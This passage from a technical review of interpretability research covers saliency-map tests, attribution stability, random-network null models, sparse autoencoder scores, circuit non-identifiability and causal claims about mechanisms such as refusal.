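| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The normal networks' maps matched the tag almost as well as those of the spurious networks, and in one case better. This supports the salience reading more directly than the watermark study does, because the tag rarely changed a normal network's prediction to any given class. (It could still have shifted the class scores without changing the prediction.)

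The blurred background gave the opposite result. The spurious networks relied on it, but their maps matched the ideal map only weakly, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35. In these experiments, then, the methods highlighted an easily visible tag that hardly affected predictions and missed a hard-to-see blur that did affect them.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. For spurious networks, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew there might be a misleading clue. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew about possible clues and had results from TCAV, which tests whether a class score responds to a user-chosen concept. SmoothGrad maps thus made people somewhat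 more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

### Information that people do not see

The similarity scores in this study can mislead because much of an ideal map is blank, so a map can resemble it by being mostly blank too. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, demonstrated a related problem with images of simple shapes, where maps of pure noise still had a similarity of 0.97 to the ideal map. The absolute values in the table are therefore hard to interpret, although comparing the two numbers in a cell is safer because both use the same ideal map.

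Cardozo and colleagues proposed another measurement. They trained 100 networks on images in which one class had an artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise) and 100 on clean images. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced a map, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks' maps of new images.

In theory, the lowest average loss that such a classifier can reach is

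1 − D_JS

in bits, where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of maps. It is 0 if the two kinds of map are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The real classifiers were usually too inaccurate for this estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The accuracy was 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise, where guessing would give 0.5. Made-up maps of pure noise got 0.51, as expected for uninformative maps. The classifier also did well on images without the artefact, with an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.90 for those from the class that had carried it in training.

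These maps contain a lot of information about training, even though people find it hard to see. This is compatible with the small variance shares in the watermark study, because relative importance reduces a map to one number, and two maps can have the same share of attribution on a logo but differ everywhere else.

However, the classifier learned from labelled maps of 140 networks, half of which were trained with the same artefact, whereas an engineer usually has one network and doesn't know what to look for. The classifier could also be accurate even if the maps highlighted the wrong pixels. If someone rearranged the pixels of every map in the same way, a sufficiently flexible classifier could still learn which maps came from networks trained with the artefact.

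### Equally accurate networks with different attributions

Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal and spurious networks on images without the tag, to see whether an engineer might notice a problem. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42. They classify this as weak or borderline similarity but still conclude that such maps would not reveal the problem. Whether these values are unusually low depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ, and Apicella and colleagues found that randomness in training alone can change attributions.

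Drawing a new training sample can have the same effect. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model by least squares to two standard normal features with correlation ρ, using n rows and a target with noise variance σ². Over repeated samples, each weight has a variance of about

σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

while the expected increase in squared error over the best possible model is about 2σ²/n, whatever the correlation. With n = 200, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the standard deviation of each weight is 0.50, but the error is only 1% above the minimum. If the features are uncorrelated, the error is the same and the standard deviation is 0.07. Two analysts with separate samples could thus have equally accurate models and very different gradient attributions. Both attributions would be correct for the model they describe. Collecting more data would reduce the disagreement, unless the features were always equal.

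Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that the choice of attribution method further complicates such comparisons. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet (DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the classification layer for the first ten passes through the data, then all the layers for another ten. They compared each network's attribution maps after pass 8 with those after pass 19, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

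By pass 19, all three had an AUC above 0.99, although DenseNet201 was less accurate than the others (93.6% against 97.3%). The researchers used two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to weight each feature map, and LayerCAM gives every cell in a feature map its own weight. They marked the pixels above a threshold in each attribution map and measured overlap as the number marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one.

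With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an average overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.690 to 0.643. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They want papers to report at least two methods, and regulators to require medical device makers to specify which one they use.

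The change of order is less clear than these averages suggest. Elangovan and Ting weight the classes by rarity, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, counts for more than half of the average. The table shows the overlap for each class, with DenseNet201 first and InceptionV3 second.

| Class | Share of test images | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.5% | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.62 |
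| Pneumonia | 25.5% | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Tuberculosis | 4.2% | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| COVID-19 | 25.0% | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.40 |
| Lung opacity | 35.8% | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

The ranking of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02, which the paper's statistical appendix describes as a negligible effect. But the method clearly affects how stable a network looks. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.72 to 0.40 when the method changes, while DenseNet201's stays almost the same. Network and method therefore interact, as the paper's title claims.

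Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 is less sensitive to the method because each of its layers receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. They report only one training run per architecture, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

They discuss the objection that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and even useful. They partly accept it, and reply that this is why one method can't support a general claim about stability. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle whether stability is desirable. Between pass 8 and pass 19, InceptionV3's F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, rose from 0.77 to 0.97. A network that improved this much may well have begun to use different parts of the X-ray, even for images it already classified correctly, and an accurate map would then have to change. An edge detector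 would have a perfect overlap of 1 for all three networks because its map never changes.

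## 2025–2026: random networks as controls, and explanations the evidence cannot tell apart

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2018 randomisation test for saliency maps, but it works for any explanation computed from a network. By 2025, many researchers were explaining networks by what happens inside them instead of scoring their inputs. Several groups tried these newer methods on networks with random weights, and the findings often looked as plausible as those from trained networks.

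In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism being studied. Researchers analyse such a system in the usual way to see what the method reports anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that explanations of neural networks need controls of this kind.

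Its first example is the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer's averages to principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Some components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. With 300 sentences, any correlation beyond about ±0.11 is significant at the 5% level, and 100 independent tests on pure noise have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one such result. The researchers expect these correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple tests.

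A probe trained to predict sentiment from the activations also did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't necessarily remove this kind of result, because random networks contain information about their input.

### What a random network preserves

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, its embedding. If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with 768 entries, the width of the standard BERT, the dot product of two such vectors is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. If we average the vectors of a 20-word sentence that contains "awful" once, and take the dot product with the vector for "awful", the word itself contributes 1/20 = 0.05, and the other 19 words together contribute noise of about ±0.008. A linear probe can therefore detect the word even though the embeddings are untrained.

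The layers above don't erase this information, because skip connections carry it past them. So the probe recovers which words are in the sentence, and those words indicate its sentiment. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues had already shown that probes on trained networks can find features that a network inherits from its embeddings but doesn't use.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by activating only a few of its many units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model describes each one from the texts that activate it. A description scores highly if a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

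In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and the third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred.

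They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and measured the descriptions' AUROC. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5, the level of guessing. Since the control had trained weights but meaningless input, while the random versions had consistent input, the scores depended much more on the consistency of the input than on the training. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and models of chess games.

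A high score for a random network isn't necessarily an error. If a latent is active only on the word "the", the description "the word 'the'" is correct and easy to use. To check for such latents, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The trained models seem to have more abstract latents, a difference the description scores don't reflect. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the scores and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

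They offer two possible reasons for the result. The first is that random networks preserve sparsity already in the data. Suppose the embeddings are x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible causes, few of them active at once, and D is a matrix. A layer that multiplies by random weights W outputs Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse causes with a different matrix. The second is that random networks add sparsity. In simulations, even dense normally distributed data became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. The researchers leave open which reason matters more in language models.

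### Circuits and algorithms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm that a network carries out. They can start with a circuit, a subnetwork that gives the right outputs by itself, and work out what each unit in it computes, or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that hold its intermediate values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether either approach leads to a single answer in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

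Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

The second approach requires testing whether a unit holds a particular value. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input, records the unit's activation, and inserts it into a run on a base input. Suppose the algorithm is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 0). In the algorithm, replacing the base value of "A or B" with its source value changes both "A or B" and the output from 0 to 1. If a unit holds "A or B", inserting its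 source activation must change the network's output in the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the intervention. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways to match intermediate values to units with perfect accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to match an algorithm to units. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem of multiple interpretations.

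Some of these explanations hardly differ. For one network, the appendix lists "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" as two algorithms and matches them to the same two units, though the second is the first with some values negated. Other differences are more serious. In the same network, either of two units can be treated as the one that computes "A or B".

Méloux and colleagues also mention, without giving numbers, that random networks that happen to compute a gate have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among its examples of plausible explanations for random networks. But such a network does compute the gate, so its circuits are evidence that a circuit can exist without training, rather than false findings like the salmon's brain activity.

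In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Because a value may be spread over many units, researchers first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, then swap part of the result and undo the map. Most use linear maps, but the theory does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any alignment map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions.

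The conditions include that different inputs produce different activations in the layer, and that every possible output results from some setting of the layer's activations. This suggests why the match is always possible. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would return, and output activations that lead to that result, so the map performs the computation instead of the network.

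In the experiments, nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised networks. They reached 100% on random language models for indirect object identification, even though such models can't do the task, which is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map distinguishes trained networks from random ones even when accuracy does not.

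Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the trivial result but assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the maps' complexity against their accuracy without this restriction.

### Testing against random networks

The direct remedy for such results is to run the same analysis on many random networks. In the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, a researcher computes a score T for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and the same score for B random networks. The p-value is

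p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just one more random network, each of the B + 1 networks would have the same probability, 1/(B + 1), of scoring highest. This is also the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The appendix applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks in each of three experiments. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. In the second, probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers note that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings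 and random layers pass it on.

The third experiment repeated an earlier study in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It used Pythia with 160 million parameters and kept the trained embeddings in the versions with random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. Training the layers therefore added something, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

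The per-layer results need a separate correction because they involve 12 tests, one for each of BERT's layers. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are not enough. Fewer are needed if T is the accuracy of each network's best layer, for the random networks as well as the trained one, because this requires only one test.

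A comparison with fully random weights can only show that training contributed something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several other null models, which remove less and so can be used to answer narrower questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score for the real network indicates |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | inputs, architecture | training contributed to the result |
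| All weights random except the embeddings | also the trained embeddings | the trained layers contributed |
| One block of layers reinitialised | all other trained weights | what that block learned contributed |
| Representation randomly rotated | distances and angles between activations | the result depends on particular units or directions |
| Labels shuffled | network and inputs | the activations are related to the labels |
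| Earlier checkpoint of the same network | what the network had learned by then | later training contributed |

The control has to suit the method. Rotating the activations makes no difference to a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights the same way gives the same predictions: (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation R. Rotation is a useful control, however, for a claim that a particular unit represents a concept.

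In the fifth row, the researcher shuffles the labels that the probe must predict and leaves the network unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues instead trained a new network on shuffled labels. Shuffling the probe's labels would not have exposed the random BERT, since its activations are related to sentiment.

For a circuit, the control can also be another part of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, two of which researchers had written into a model by hand. To test equivalence, they check whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. To test independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's performance is still related to the full model's. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and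 measure how much performance changes when they remove one of the added connections. If removing an original connection changes performance no more than this, that connection is probably unnecessary.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | failed | passed | passed |
| Indirect object identification | failed | failed | failed |
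| Choosing a later year | failed | failed | failed |
| Completing code documentation | failed | failed | passed |

Passing means the test found no violation, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks. Removing 20% of the connections from two of these circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

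### When one explanation is best

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler substitute for the network, and judges it by how well it answers questions about the network. A researcher has to choose three things. The first is a distribution μ over causal queries, for example "What would the output be if this unit were zero?" The second is a class of admissible explanations, such as linear probes or circuits, and the third is an error measure d. If a(q) is the network's answer to the query q, and a_c(q) is the answer according to explanation c, the average error of c is

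L(c) = E[d(a(q), a_c(q))], with q drawn from μ

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when the queries are interchange interventions and d is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Evidence can also fail to distinguish between attributions. For example, an explanation of the pay model f = x₁x₂ at the row (1, 1), with the reference (0, 0), can take the form c₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if the reference replaces it. If the only queries are the full row and the reference row, every explanation with c₀ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1 matches the model exactly on both. The scores (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, because completeness alone determines only their sum.

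Adding the two queries that replace one feature at a time, with all four weighted equally and the error squared, makes the best explanation unique. Its scores are (1/2, 1/2) and c₀ = −1/4, but its answer to every query is off by 1/4, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent a product. A unique explanation can therefore fit poorly, which is why the researchers recommend reporting the lowest error that any admissible explanation achieves.

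Their minimal example is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units copy the input, A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A or B. An explanation is a circuit that contains neither unit, one of them, or both. It sets any unit it leaves out to 0 and ignores interventions on that unit. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output differs from the network's if X is 1 half the time.

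| Query | Neither unit | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B = 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Without interventions, the circuits with only A, only B, and both units all have no errors. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both units, but no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between the other two. With the interventions included, only the circuit with both units has no errors. For instance, do(A = 1) makes the network output 1 for either input, whereas the circuit with only B still outputs X.

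Adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. The useful queries are obvious in this example. But in a large network, different pathways may matter for different inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between them. For example, a probe on two units that always agree could use either unit and make the same predictions. The usual remedy is to restrict the class of explanations, such as by penalising large weights. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like A and B. Researchers have seen this in language models, where other components compensate when one is disabled. The remedy in this case is to ask more varied questions about interventions.

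The two overlap more than this division suggests. A researcher who only observes the network with A and B also has too little evidence. The interventions supply the missing evidence, and the only explanation that remains contains both pathways.

More than one explanation of a network can beat a null model. Suppose the researcher builds 20 random versions of this network, and no one-unit circuit in any of them outputs X correctly. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B then each beat all 20 and get a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. The test compares each explanation with explanations of random networks, so it can't distinguish two explanations of the same network that have equal scores.

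A method can give a unique explanation even for a random network. For example, a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights has exactly one best solution for any set of activations, including those of a random BERT. Controls and identifiability therefore address separate problems, and a claim about a network's mechanism needs both.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A third problem arises when researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) address it in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

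If a layer's activations predict refusal, the evidence is an association. Refusal is decodable from that layer, but something in an earlier layer could be a confounder. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, there is evidence of an intervention effect, but only for this particular edit on the tested prompts. This does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The highest rung of the causal ladder concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered.

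Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often present evidence from a lower rung as if it answered a question on a higher one. For instance, an accurate description of when a latent is active does not confirm the latent's role in the computation. They ask researchers to name the quantity they want to know, the interventions that define it, and the explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart.

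Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for some of these claims, since anyone with access to a network can rerun the same prompt with different activations and see whether the model refuses. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only the concept the researcher intended. The paper gives an example in which sentiment and topic always change together in the data, so a method can't recover them separately from those data.

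Joshi and colleagues' approach agrees with the Dead Salmons framework on most points and differs mainly in emphasis. They focus mostly on whether a finding will still hold under new conditions, while the Dead Salmons paper puts more weight on null models and statistical uncertainty.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers don't think explanations need to be unique, or even causal. In 2025, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argued that explanations are descriptive statistics of a function f. The mean of a dataset is correct even though many other datasets have the same mean. Similarly, integrated gradients with a stated baseline are a well-defined summary of f, whatever other summaries exist. This view suits attributions well, since much of the disagreement about them is about what readers infer from a correctly computed number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the view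 for questions about what a network does without intervention, but objects that a claim such as "this component carries out this step" is about interventions and needs causal evidence.

Mechanistic realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The framework is compatible with this, but a realist still needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. Simplicity helps only to a degree. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

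Others judge an explanation by its usefulness, and Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps people predict or control a network. But a test of usefulness also needs a random network for comparison. A probe on a BERT with random weights is somewhat useful as a classifier, because it predicts sentiment better than guessing, but it contains no information about what BERT learned in training.

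An explanation can also predict a network's outputs well and still be useless for controlling them. In the network with two copies of the input, the circuit with only A predicts every output correctly. But if an engineer relies on that circuit and disables A to stop the output from following the input, the output will still follow it, because B also passes the input on.
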